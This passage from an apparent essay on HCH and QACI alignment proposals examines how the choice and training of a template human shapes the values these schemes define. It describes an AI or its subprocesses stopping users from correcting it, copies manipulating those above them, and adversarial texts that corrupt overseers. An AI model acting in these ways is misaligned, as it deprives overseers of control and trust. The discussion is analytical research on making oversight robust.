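Adding copies drives the second term towards zero and leaves the first alone.

| Number of judges | Different people, independent errors | Copies of one person, half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.02% |
| 101 | Practically 0% | 5.00% |

The figures in both columns are optimistic. Real people share a language, live in the same century and have often had similar schooling, so their errors are never fully independent. Copies of Hugh start in the same state, and unless the definition adds some randomness, seven copies who read the same message give the same reply, so their vote has the same 10% error as a single copy. To gain anything from a vote, Hugh has to vary the wording or give different copies different considerations. A mixed group at the base of the tree might do better, but it would bring other problems.

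Hugh can be wrong about what is good by his own standards, even if the tree's verdict defines "good". He would presumably take back his verdict on Ines's diaries if somebody pointed out that the brother had changed his mind. Other people can also think that his standards themselves are off, for instance that he cares too much about promises and too little about the historical record. More thinking might reveal the first kind of mistake to Hugh, but neither he nor his copies will see a misplaced standard as a mistake.

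Copying does have one clear advantage over an ordinary committee, which is that copies of one person mostly lack rival interests. People in real organizations put much of their effort into guarding against one another. A tree of Hughs would have little need to, so it could probably cooperate on a scale that no human institution has managed.

### Attractors

In this arithmetic, a blind spot stays the same size however deep the tree is. Other traits may grow with depth. Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, suggested thinking about HCH in terms of attractors. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a changing system moves towards from many starting points. Steiner used the word for any property that passes from the answers a person reads into the answers they write. If Hugh becomes more indignant when he reads indignant replies, indignation can travel up the tree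 from one copy to the next.

Steiner's main observation was that an attractor has to repair itself, so when an input departs slightly from the pattern, the person's natural reaction must produce an output that departs from it less. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on is a terrible attractor, because small copying errors would ruin it. The same is probably true of the text V in Christiano's fixed-point example, which disorients its readers into repeating it. Steiner expected the big attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11".

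A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Put sternness on a scale, and suppose that Hugh writes at level 1 when he has no help and adds a fraction b of whatever sternness he finds in the replies he reads:

s₀ = 1, and sₙ₊₁ = 1 + b × sₙ.

With b = 0.9, the levels run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The copy at the top of a ten-level tree writes at about 6.5, and as the tree gets deeper, the top copy's level approaches 1/(1 − b) = 10. Disturbances fade higher up the tree. If something makes one copy in a very deep tree write at 4 instead of 10, the copy above writes at 4.6, and the gap from 10 shrinks by a tenth at each further level.

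A second person might be just as stern as Hugh when working alone but have b = 0.8. A very deep tree of copies of this person approaches 5, half of Hugh's level. Nobody could tell the two apart by interviewing them separately, because they differ only in how they respond to people like themselves. Real traits surely aren't linear, and a self-aware Hugh might discount stern replies instead of adding to them. Still, the example gives a reason to doubt that the tree has each trait in the same proportion as the person.

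Overcorrection causes a different problem. If b = −1, the sequence runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and the verdict depends on whether the tree has an odd or an even number of levels. Similar cycles can occur more generally. If messages have a maximum length and Hugh's replies involve no chance, there are only finitely many possible tables listing an answer to every question. Each level's table determines the next, so the tables must eventually repeat, but they may cycle instead of settling on one. A question avoids this problem if its chains of subquestions end and the tree is deep enough to contain them. If Hugh always asks for another opinion, the chains never end, and the answer may keep changing as levels are added.

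The 2022 paper focused on the more dramatic danger that a copy might read something that changed its goals and begin to manipulate the copies above it. Political ideologies are evidence that texts can do this to people. The student thought that a level-headed exemplar in a working frame of mind would resist bad ideological arguments, and that copies exchanging 280-character messages would seldom meet a convincing one. Collman pointed out that the first 280 characters only have to prompt the reader to ask a question whose answer takes the conversion further.

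Steiner thought that changes to the set-up could remove attractors fairly easily, which makes them less alarming in that respect than a brainwashing text. But they are more likely to occur, because ordinary human habits produce them, whereas it usually takes a powerful adversary to find a text that exploits a rare weakness. The student, who had until then thought mostly of flashing lights and their written equivalents, agreed after reading Steiner. A mild habit in a prospective template, such as deferring to whoever sounds confident, may therefore deserve more attention than susceptibility to some exotic argument.

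### Which version of the person?

Hugh's sternness varies from day to day, so the definition needs to fix one version of him. Tamsin Leake's proposal QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual intervals", does this unusually directly by tying the definition to one recorded period of a real person's life. An AI generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to a user's computer. The user opens it, thinks for a day and sends back a file, called the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. Its goal then depends on what the user would have sent back if the question had been different.

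Write a(q) for the answer the user would have sent on receiving q. A simple version starts with q₀, a request for a utility function that represents human values, and continues with

qₙ₊₁ = a(qₙ).

Each imagined user receives the previous one's file and tries to improve on it, until one begins the answer with an agreed phrase meaning that the work is finished. The formal mathematics after that phrase becomes the AI's goal. The random file is there so the AI can identify the exact place in the world where the imagined questions should go. Leake and Persson worked on stating the whole plan as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

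QACI normally produces a chain, whereas HCH produces a tree, because Leake expects users mostly to call on themselves in sequence. But the user may instead ask, for example, for fifty chains with different prompts and a final one to combine their results, or may hand over to a different kind of long deliberation. The person's judgment on that one day therefore determines how the deliberation works as well as what goes into it. Nobody got much further towards a selection procedure than a reader in an online discussion of the plan, who, in trying to summarize it, described the ideal user as "competent" and "honourable" and named two living thinkers as examples.

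Fixing the day in advance prevents the AI from influencing the person whose answers define its goal, at least by ordinary means, because the interval is over before the AI begins to pursue any goal. This locks in the user's values, which Leake considered desirable, but it also locks in the day, including any bad mood. Leake listed possible remedies, including longer intervals and having the system pick at random from a large number of intervals, to get a wider range of views from the same user. Random picking should help with passing moods, but not with a mood that lasts for years or with the effects of age.

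People underestimate how much they will change as they get older. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little. Memory may exaggerate past change, so the gap between reports and predictions doesn't measure the error exactly. Still, if a forty-year-old Hugh sincerely tells the selectors that his values have settled, that is weak evidence that they have, because people of almost any age would say the same.

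The AI would not know the person perfectly either. In QACI as Leake explains it, the AI has many hypotheses about which world the user is in and what the user would answer. It gives each one a probability pᵢ and chooses the action A with the highest value of

Σ pᵢ × Uᵢ(A),

where Uᵢ is the utility function that the user would return if hypothesis i were true. The AI therefore acts on a blend of possible users. The same reader worried that some of the hypotheses might be malign and suggested drawing one at random instead. If malign hypotheses had 5% of the probability, there would then be a 95% chance that they had no influence at all, whereas in a blend they always have a little. Either way, the actual person enters the calculation only as well as the AI can guess.

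### How far apart do people start?

This matters because people differ in more than trivial ways. The best evidence on specialists comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers 100 philosophical questions, and 1,785 responded. On the most general question about ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% towards deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could endorse more than one. In a trolley case like Push, 22% would push and 56% would not.

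The philosophers' disagreement about eating animals would have immediate practical effects. About 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, 26% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism. If we treat these as exclusive choices, two philosophers drawn at random from those who made one would disagree about 60% of the time. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, so a machine that took its definition of "good" from one of these two philosophers might act very differently from one that used the other's.

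In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published a larger survey of the general public, with responses to three sacrificial dilemmas from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, diverting the trolley was the most acceptable sacrifice and pushing someone was the least, but acceptance varied substantially between countries. Overall, about four in five respondents accepted diverting the trolley, and about half accepted pushing.

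That last figure is more than twice the share of philosophers who would push. The comparison is rough, because the samples and wording differ and people who volunteer for online moral dilemmas are not typical of their countries. Still, it suggests that recruiting a template from philosophy departments probably means taking a side on some questions before considering any individual candidate.

Temperament explains less of this than one might expect. Extraversion predicted verified experts' judgments about free will in the work by Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, but David Yaden and Derek Anderson found little or no support in a broader 2021 study for the idea that personality or demographics predict philosophical views. They gave 314 professional philosophers an earlier version of the PhilPapers questions, together with measures of personality, well-being and life experience. Some other traits did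 predict the philosophers' views, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Philosophers with more interest in numbers tended towards consequentialism, and those with lower well-being tended towards hard determinism, the view that nobody has free will because prior causes fix everything we do.

These are correlations, and a bleak philosophy might as easily lower someone's well-being as result from it. The weak results matter more than the strong ones when choosing a template. If personality scores don't predict what philosophers believe, selectors can't use a personality profile to work out what values a tree would define. They would have to ask the candidate directly, and the answers might no longer hold after three million years of labour.

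### Would long reflection remove the differences?

Defenders of HCH can accept all of this but reply that it concerns people who have hardly begun to think. Each philosopher has only one career, and much of their disagreement may depend on facts and arguments that nobody has found yet but that the copies in a large tree could find. The shared ranking of trolley cases across 42 countries is at least compatible with a common moral core beneath the local variation. The copies would also know about order effects, status-seeking and attractors, since they could read the research on them.

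Someone defending Christiano's 2012 proposal gave an ingenious version of this reply, arguing that the people inside the process can seal off part of it and study that part from the outside. If we can predict today that long isolation will make them strange, they can predict it too and take precautions. So any failure that we can foresee, and that they could fix by noticing it, should not occur.

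A sceptic called this an almost fully general counterargument, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some possible failures himself and did not trust other people to think of them, even in ideal conditions. They might also think of them too late, after altering themselves. A third participant suggested a compromise: the humans need only a critical set of considerations at the start and can work out the rest from there. The sceptic agreed. This is sensible, but with a single template the result depends on whether that one person already has the critical set, and only people outside the tree could check.

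The reply also assumes that Hugh wants his views to change. Many people have social reasons not to reconsider opinions that their friendships or careers depend on, and some sincerely want to protect their convictions from further argument. A tree built on such a person could reflect for three million years without reconsidering those views. The designer of a rival scheme made a similar criticism of the 2012 proposal, arguing that simulating a whole person reproduces the person's biases along with the reasoning, and that even history's most virtuous people have glaring moral flaws in hindsight. The rival scheme would extract only the standards that people implicitly appeal to when they reason about what they ought to do, and extrapolate from those. Another participant doubted that this would work, because such standards may leave most moral questions open, to be settled by people's surroundings.

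There is even some reason to expect reflection to push people apart, because long reflection consists largely of moving from familiar cases to strange ones. A program that learns to detect bone tumours from one hospital's X-rays may rely on the tint of those images, so that it performs well there but fails at a hospital whose machine produces a different tint. Two such programs can agree on every familiar image for different reasons and disagree only on unfamiliar ones. People's moral judgments may work similarly. Two neighbours who agree about lying, theft and the care of children might disagree completely about whether it is acceptable to copy and delete a mind.

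Reflection probably removes some kinds of difference between templates more than others. Suppose a second template, Marta, comes from a family that never spoke about the war, and very much wishes she could have read her grandfather's diary. She and Hugh may disagree about Ines partly because Marta overestimates what historians can learn from one more diary. The copies of Marta in her tree could discover and correct that. They could also notice if her verdict changed with the order of the considerations, which Marta herself would regard as a fault. But suppose the copies in both trees know the same facts and each tree's judgments have become perfectly consistent, and Marta still gives the record more weight against the promise than Hugh does. Her copies could correct this as a bias only if they saw it as one, and they would be judging it with the same sense of what matters that produced it.

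No experiment has come close to testing whether such differences survive ideal reflection. The philosophers' disagreements are only weak evidence that the differences survive a career of ordinary reflection, because the profession rewards people for defending distinctive positions. It is therefore a guess that people would converge enough to make the choice of template unimportant.

### Would each tree accept the other person?

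One could ask the tree built on Hugh whether it would accept Marta as the template in his place, and ask Marta's tree the same about Hugh. Each tree should first be able to examine the other's verdicts and reasoning on a range of hard cases, including Ines's, since otherwise it would be judging the other by reputation alone.

If both trees refuse, the choice between Hugh and Marta matters by the standards of both, and the hoped-for convergence has failed for this pair. A split result is harder to interpret. If Hugh's tree accepts Marta and hers rejects him, Marta may have seen a flaw that he can't see, or she may just be less tolerant. Selectors should not automatically prefer the person whom both trees accept, because that rule favors whoever is least willing to accept others.

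If both accept, the choice between them probably matters little to either, but they don't necessarily agree. Hugh might accept Marta out of modesty, or because he thinks her errors would be tolerable. The trees might also say yes strategically, since Collman's point that answers are actions applies here too. And two people with the same blind spot will approve of each other more readily than people without it would approve of either, as two slaveholders in the eighteenth century might have done.

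Acceptance also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose the weight people give to promises is scored from 0 to 10, and each tree accepts anyone within 2 points of its own template. If Hugh is at 7, Marta at 5 and a third candidate, Tomas, at 3, then Hugh and Marta accept each other, and so do Marta and Tomas, but Hugh and Tomas do not. A long enough chain of such approvals could link almost any two people, so selectors would have to test every pair directly. Even if all the members of a group accepted one another, that would show only that the group's trees were acceptable to its own members.

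## What does training the template human change?

Selectors who can't find a good enough template might try to train someone to be one. Most defenders of HCH assume some preparation anyway. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano asked how hard it would be to corrupt a person with a single question. He pictured "a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher" whom others had already briefed on every danger they could think of.

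Hugh could practise splitting questions, learn facts, or take instruction in norms, meaning what to value and how to weigh it. Only instruction in norms is openly meant to shape his values. But any of this training replaces h in the formula with a new template h′, and HCH_h′ is not guaranteed to give the same verdicts as HCH_h.

Learning facts is the easiest kind of training to defend. If Hugh learns that almost no diaries survive from the brother's regiment, copy B will report that the historian's need is greater than it looked, and the Hugh of last month would presumably welcome the correction. But somebody has to choose which facts he learns. Hugh could spend a month reading about families humiliated by published diaries, or about atrocities that only private diaries revealed. Both courses could be entirely accurate and still probably leave him with different feelings about Ines.

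Learning to split questions well involves norms as well as technique. In Christiano's example, someone who wants to help a user asks two subquestions that look harmless: what does the user want, and what behaviour is best according to those values? The second subquestion turns a rough guess about the user's values into a target. If the guess is wrong, the behaviour that scores best on it may include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano later recommended asking what one should do given a best guess about the user's values, because "check with the user" is then a possible answer. He thought that people would need more than good sense to avoid such mistakes. Hugh therefore needs to be taught, among other things, the norm that people should stay in control.

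### High and low bandwidth

How much training Hugh needs depends on how much he may see at once. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguished two versions of the human in Christiano's scheme. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as time allows, and mainly needs to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer handles only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread.

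Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ inputs and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders worked out how much text these numbers allow. Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10,000² = 10⁸ possibilities. Ordinary English is more predictable, so 10⁸ inputs allow about ten words of it, and 10³⁰ about 38. Copy A's question in the tree about the diaries ("Does a promise still bind once the person who received it is dead?") has thirteen words, so it would probably be too long for the safe set.

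The reason for such a severe limit is security. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes a person stop cooperating, and ten copies who read the same attack will all fail in the same way. He hoped to split every question until the pieces were simpler than the simplest attack. To measure simplicity, he imagined picking questions at random, partly by picking a question and then one of its subquestions. If µ(Q) is the chance of getting Q in this way, its complexity is

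k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A subquestion that could have come from many questions is more likely to turn up, so it counts as simpler. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculated that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original question, so someone who reads the subquestion should have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing where it came from. On this account, keeping Hugh ignorant of the context helps protect him.

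A small set of inputs also makes testing possible. Christiano estimated that one person working full time and inventing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year. At that rate, 10⁸ questions would take 500 years of work, but he expected people looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He thought the overseer could probably be strengthened against any attacks they found. Some of Hugh's training would therefore prepare him for attacks that testers had already discovered.

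Saunders concluded that because the set of permitted inputs is finite, someone could record Hugh's reply to each one and then replace him with the list. A high-bandwidth Hugh can read a summary of a hard decision and judge it sensibly without a theory of how he does so. For the low-bandwidth tree to make the same decision, somebody must first work out the reasoning explicitly, in steps small enough for the list, and teach those steps to Hugh. Saunders thought this included an explicit method for making progress on philosophical questions, which nobody has. He became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he realized that it was meant to use low bandwidth.

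### A skill that disappears in small pieces

Christiano took up an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals. Someone who has seen many English phrases alongside their French translations can translate new ones, but often can't explain how. They can use this knowledge only when they read a whole sentence, so if copies of this person each see a fragment, the translation gets worse. Christiano wrote that after enough rounds of splitting, the group might know no French at all and be able to recommend only that the user consult a dictionary. He proposed to split the tasks anyway and accept an "impoverished overseer".

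In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that the loss would extend beyond translation. People also use knowledge they can't put into words when they work out what a request means, what the person making it cares about, and how to balance the two. Dai expected an overseer who had to do this in fragments to be overly literal and to miss ambiguity.

Dai later asked Christiano to show how a tree would interpret a sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano proposed cutting the sentence in two at every possible place, asking copies for the plausible meanings of each part, and asking other copies how those meanings combine. This gives one reading fairly directly. But Dai had chosen the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous, and Christiano conceded that the tree would have to go much deeper to find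 the other reading, perhaps by searching a very large collection of examples.

Moral judgment probably suffers a similar loss. Suppose Ines writes a forty-page letter. A Hugh who reads all of it might notice that she never calls her brother's request a promise until the historian gets in touch, or that she describes the diaries so tenderly that she seems to be asking for permission to keep them. He can feel that these details matter without having a rule about them. If he sees ten words at a time, he learns only that a dying man asked his sister for something and she agreed.

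The loss is also unlikely to affect all considerations equally. A short message can state a duty or the number of people helped, but it usually cannot convey tone or the history of a relationship. A low-bandwidth tree would therefore tend to give too much weight to whatever is easy to state, even if Hugh himself does not. Training could teach him to ask about tone, but he would then be judging by a checklist someone had thought of in advance, which is a different skill from the one he had as a reader.

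Christiano replied to the translation example that a tree doesn't need a skill if it learns to draw safely on outside sources, including human experts. Dai saw the same dilemma with experts, since one who reads large pieces may be corrupted by them and one who reads small pieces can't supply the missing knowledge. In the discussion that followed, Christiano acknowledged that his approach might lead to a world where "moral progress has slowed relative to other kinds of progress". He wanted an AI that could discuss this risk with people and act reasonably given its limits.

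In a definition of "good", though, outside help also brings in other people's values. If the Hughs ask a rabbi to read Ines's whole letter and tell them what matters in it, the rabbi's judgment enters the definition alongside Hugh's.

Dai and Saunders also disagreed about whether training could prepare someone for low-bandwidth work. Saunders imagined a community of AI researchers taking a long time to work out how to spot an ambiguity and then teaching the overseer to do it. Dai could think only of training that amounted to telling the person to "execute this hand-coded algorithm", and compared the copies to "human transistors". Saunders answered that instructing a person can be much easier than writing a program, since people can list the meanings of a word without anyone first compiling a dictionary. Dai pointed out that dictionaries already exist and are not that expensive to make. Christiano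 thought that even a person restricted to small inputs could express far more than hand-written code.

Dai's worry resembles Yudkowsky's about people who operate a machine they don't understand, and it seems the more serious one here. There is less reason to choose Hugh carefully the more he follows steps that other people devised.

### What happened when people tried it

Ought, a non-profit research organization, tested splitting with real people between 2018 and 2020. Later progress in AI has not made these experiments obsolete, because they involved only people.

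Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, drawn from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer its question or split it further. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so the participants finished only a few. The organizers were confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

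After the sessions, Ought's organizers wanted a stable group that could build up expertise in splitting questions. They found that the 90-second limit caused frantic activity, and came to prefer character limits, such as 400 in and out. They also found that participants needed shared norms, for example about whether to use all their time or hand some back. The participants proposed such norms but did not follow them consistently. Copies of Hugh would at least start with the same habits, although those habits might be bad.

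In Ought's companion project, Relay, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in sequence rather than in a tree. Each had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to the next person. In total, 103 volunteers spent about 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code persisted to the 41st player. Ought found that newcomers tried to make as much progress as they could themselves, and usually needed several attempts to learn to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next player. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to know how many failures the ten-minute limit caused. A computer can also check the answer to a puzzle, but if 41 Hughs passed along a mistake in an argument about promises, it might never be found.

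Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

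| What the judges evaluated | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of all verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The table overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. With other reasonable rules, accuracy on the largest arguments fell to 59% or 55%, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim. The difference between the two larger kinds of argument may also be due to chance.

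Under one rule, Ought found that the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, the judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. One claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation. The method rejected some true claims for a related reason. One paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

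This is very close to what Dai predicted, and it happened with film reviews, which are much easier than ethics. It also conflicts with the security argument, because judges sometimes need the context that Christiano wanted each subquestion to leave out. Ought suggested better instructions and training for judges, among other remedies, but had not yet tried them.

### Finding and training good judges

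*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, sets out a research programme for this human side of the problem. It focuses on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would have a threshold. It would improve the judgment of people who give up a bias when someone points it out, but worsen the judgment of those who enjoy hearing the bias confirmed.

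Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" because of results from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. These superforecasters improved further with practice and by working in teams. Among ordinary forecasters, a brief course in probability still improved predictions one or two years later. Irving and Askell emphasized that judging ability is not the same as knowledge. Expertise in one subject often doesn't carry over to another, but they thought skill at evaluating arguments might.

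They also saw that this programme would be hardest on value-laden questions, where researchers have no known answers to score a judge against. Any filter for good judges could also bias the selection. If the test's designers think that a good judge of arguments about promises considers consequences, the test will select people who consider consequences.

Most of the experiments since then have given judges assistance and measured the effect, with little systematic training. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text under time pressure. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates between people who had read the text. Judges who had not read it were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In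 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

Two studies from 2025 are closer to the problem of choosing a template. Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change, and showed them AI systems debating disputed factual claims. Debate raised accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only about 5 among sceptics. So the effect of the same help depended on people's starting beliefs, even on questions of fact. *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, tested ways of helping people check facts. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

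These experiments are encouraging for the parts of the tree that deal with facts. Copy B1, for example, could surely benefit from a good debate about soldiers' diaries. But they all needed an answer key, so they couldn't show whether training makes anyone better at weighing a promise against a historian's curiosity.

### Does teaching change values?

Teachers can change moral opinions quite quickly, whether or not they improve moral judgment. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a controlled experiment with 1,332 students in four large university philosophy classes. They assigned about half to material on the ethics of eating meat and the rest to material on charitable giving. Each student had one philosophical article to read, an optional video, and a 50-minute group discussion.

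Afterwards, 43% of students in the meat group and 29% in the comparison group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical. Students might have said this to please their teachers, but the researchers also had 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the comparison group.

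In a second study by the same researchers, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Half the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions.

These effects are modest, and most students probably didn't change their minds. But the intervention took only an hour or two, while a template human might train for years. If Hugh were one of the students the class persuaded, HCH defined on him before the class could disagree with HCH defined on him afterward about whether to keep billions of animals in factory farms.

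The experiments don't show whether the students' values changed or they only gained new information. Some may have learned how farms treat animals and applied values they already held, while others may have started giving animals more weight. Training can evidently change people's conclusions without making their judgment more consistent. Years of training in philosophy did not make people's answers in the trolley experiments depend any less on the order of the cases, so those experiments give little support for the idea that the students also became better at moral reasoning.

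### Education or indoctrination?

Few people would call that philosophy class indoctrination, although it changed some students' values. The subject matter of a class matters less here than whether its method depends on the quality of the reasons, because a teacher can indoctrinate people with true beliefs. One could check this by having equally good teachers spend the same effort arguing for the opposite conclusion with a similar group. If both classes persuade equally well, the students are probably responding to the teaching and not to the arguments. The 2020 experiment doesn't provide this check, because its comparison group studied charity, not a defence of eating meat.

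Another approach is to ask the person. Before the training, Hugh can examine the syllabus and methods, talk to people who have completed the course, and say whether he wants a Hugh trained this way to take his place. Afterward, the trained Hugh can say whether he thinks the training should have happened. Each can approve or disapprove, so there are four possible results.

| Hugh before training | Hugh after training | What this shows |
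|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | Endorses it | The change is acceptable by both sets of standards, so neither Hugh has a complaint. |
| Rejects it | Endorses it | Either he learned something whose value he couldn't see in advance, or the training produced its own approval. |
| Endorses it | Rejects it | The training left him able to criticize it. It may have gone wrong, or it may have spoiled his judgment of it. |
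| Rejects it | Rejects it | The training fails by the standards of the only person it changed. |

The second row is the difficult one. A boy who hated piano lessons may be grateful for them at thirty, but a man whose family begged him not to join a cult may be just as grateful for the cult. It helps to ask the trained Hugh to state his old objections in terms the earlier Hugh would have accepted, and then to answer them with reasons the earlier Hugh would have recognized as relevant. If he can only say that he didn't understand back then, the selectors have no evidence either way. If they can't tell whether the training was more like the piano lessons or the cult, they should keep the untrained Hugh, or limit the course to facts and skills that he did accept.

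Two endorsements are reassuring but not conclusive, since plenty of people join a movement eagerly and stay happy in it. The first endorsement also means little if Hugh didn't know what he was agreeing to. He can't fully know beforehand, because most of the class consists of coming to understand an argument for vegetarianism. But he can approve the method without knowing the conclusion. For example, he could agree to read the best case on each side and discuss both with people who disagree.

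If Hugh wanted the training but now regrets it, his regret is useful evidence, because indoctrination usually teaches people to approve of having been indoctrinated. The selectors should look closely at his reasons, since he may have discovered that the readings left out the strongest replies, or he may just have found the work tedious. If Hugh rejects the training both before and after it, other people might still prefer the trained Hugh, but they would be relying on their own values rather than his.

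The selectors have to record Hugh's answer before the course starts, because nobody can restore the untrained Hugh afterwards. They should also ask him about the whole programme instead of letting each version of him approve only the next step. Twenty short courses could each seem reasonable to the Hugh about to take it, and together produce a man the first Hugh would never have agreed to become.

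## What should the instructions say, and do their authors become the source of the values?

Instead of reshaping Hugh through years of training, selectors could give him a manual. He would keep his feelings about promises and the dead, and follow written rules on how to split a question, when to answer and when to refuse. If those rules settle every case, the tree returns the judgments of whoever wrote them rather than Hugh's, which is hardly what Christiano meant by "a human's enlightened judgment".

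### Bob, the table and the manual

William Saunders thought people often trusted HCH for an incomplete reason. In a 2019 post, he described three versions of the human at its base.

In one version, somebody hires Bob on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, without preparing him. Bob reads a question in ordinary language, thinks for a short time, sends subquestions to other workers and returns an answer. His own judgment determines the answer, so trusting the tree of workers means trusting Bob. Because he means well, thinks in human concepts and writes messages that outsiders can read, one might expect the whole tree to reason roughly as people do and to respect roughly what they value.

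In another version, a lookup table replaces Bob as the "human" in the tree. A research team led by Alice writes down 100 million queries that, they claim, cover all human reasoning. For each query, they add the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies, so the team makes every judgment in the table beforehand. People would rely on the team's knowledge of AI safety, on proofs about the table and on demonstrations that it works. At ten minutes per entry and 2,000 working hours a year, the table would take about 8,300 years of labour, so the team would have to be large. A thousand people would need about eight years, and they would not all share Alice's views about promises.

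In the remaining version, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split and answer questions corrigibly, meaning in a way that helps people and leaves them in control. Bob studies the manual and applies it while the team checks his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so they know what sort of answers he will produce. Saunders compared this to translation, where writing out every ten-word English sentence with its German equivalent would take far too long, but a trained person can translate any of them on request. Bob is likewise "a compressed lookup table", useful only because the full table is too long to write. He fills in the details of a method that Alice's team has fixed, so trust again depends on the team's preparation, including how well they can predict Bob.

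Saunders wanted people to keep the prepared versions in mind because he found it hard to believe that a tree of unprepared Bobs could keep growing safely. One of them might hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident.

The comparison with translation doesn't hold for questions of value. Anyone fluent in both languages can check Bob's translations. But when Bob answers whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died, Alice's team can check the quality of his answer only by seeing whether it agrees with their own view.

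Wei Dai objected that the prepared versions give up an advantage that had attracted people to Christiano's approach. Dai quoted Daniel Dewey, who had compared that approach with a rival programme in which researchers must notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. Dewey thought a system that learned to reason in ways people endorse would cope better with unforeseen problems. Dai asked whether researchers would again have to foresee everything if Bob only unpacks a table that Alice's team has compressed.

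Saunders agreed "to some extent". With the table, the team needs some way to fix every mistake, which could take a great deal of work. When he works from the manual, Bob can repair some mistakes himself, for instance by noticing a typo and answering the question the writer meant, though he will notice much less if he sees only a few words at a time. Saunders also thought a huge table had an advantage over a short formal theory, because the team can make it more robust by adding entries, such as misspelled versions of every question or a thousand sanity checks to flag that something has gone wrong. He concluded that the problem could be easier than the one the rival programme faces but was still tricky.

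This reply works for typos because Bob and Alice agree on what a typo is. It works less well when the manual omits a moral consideration. Suppose the authors forgot about people named in private papers, and Bob realizes that publishing the diaries might expose a living deserter. If he may depart from the manual, he can correct the omission, but he uses his own values to decide when to depart, so the verdict depends on who he is. If he must follow the manual, the verdict reflects the authors' values and whatever they forgot.

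### What a manual has to settle

A manual needs a rule for when to stop splitting questions. In Ines's tree, copy A1 answered a question about wronging the dead from intuition alone. A rule to answer whenever one feels sure would let intuitions like this into the verdict unexamined. But if A1 has to keep splitting until only questions of fact remain, A1 never finishes, because no collection of facts settles the question.

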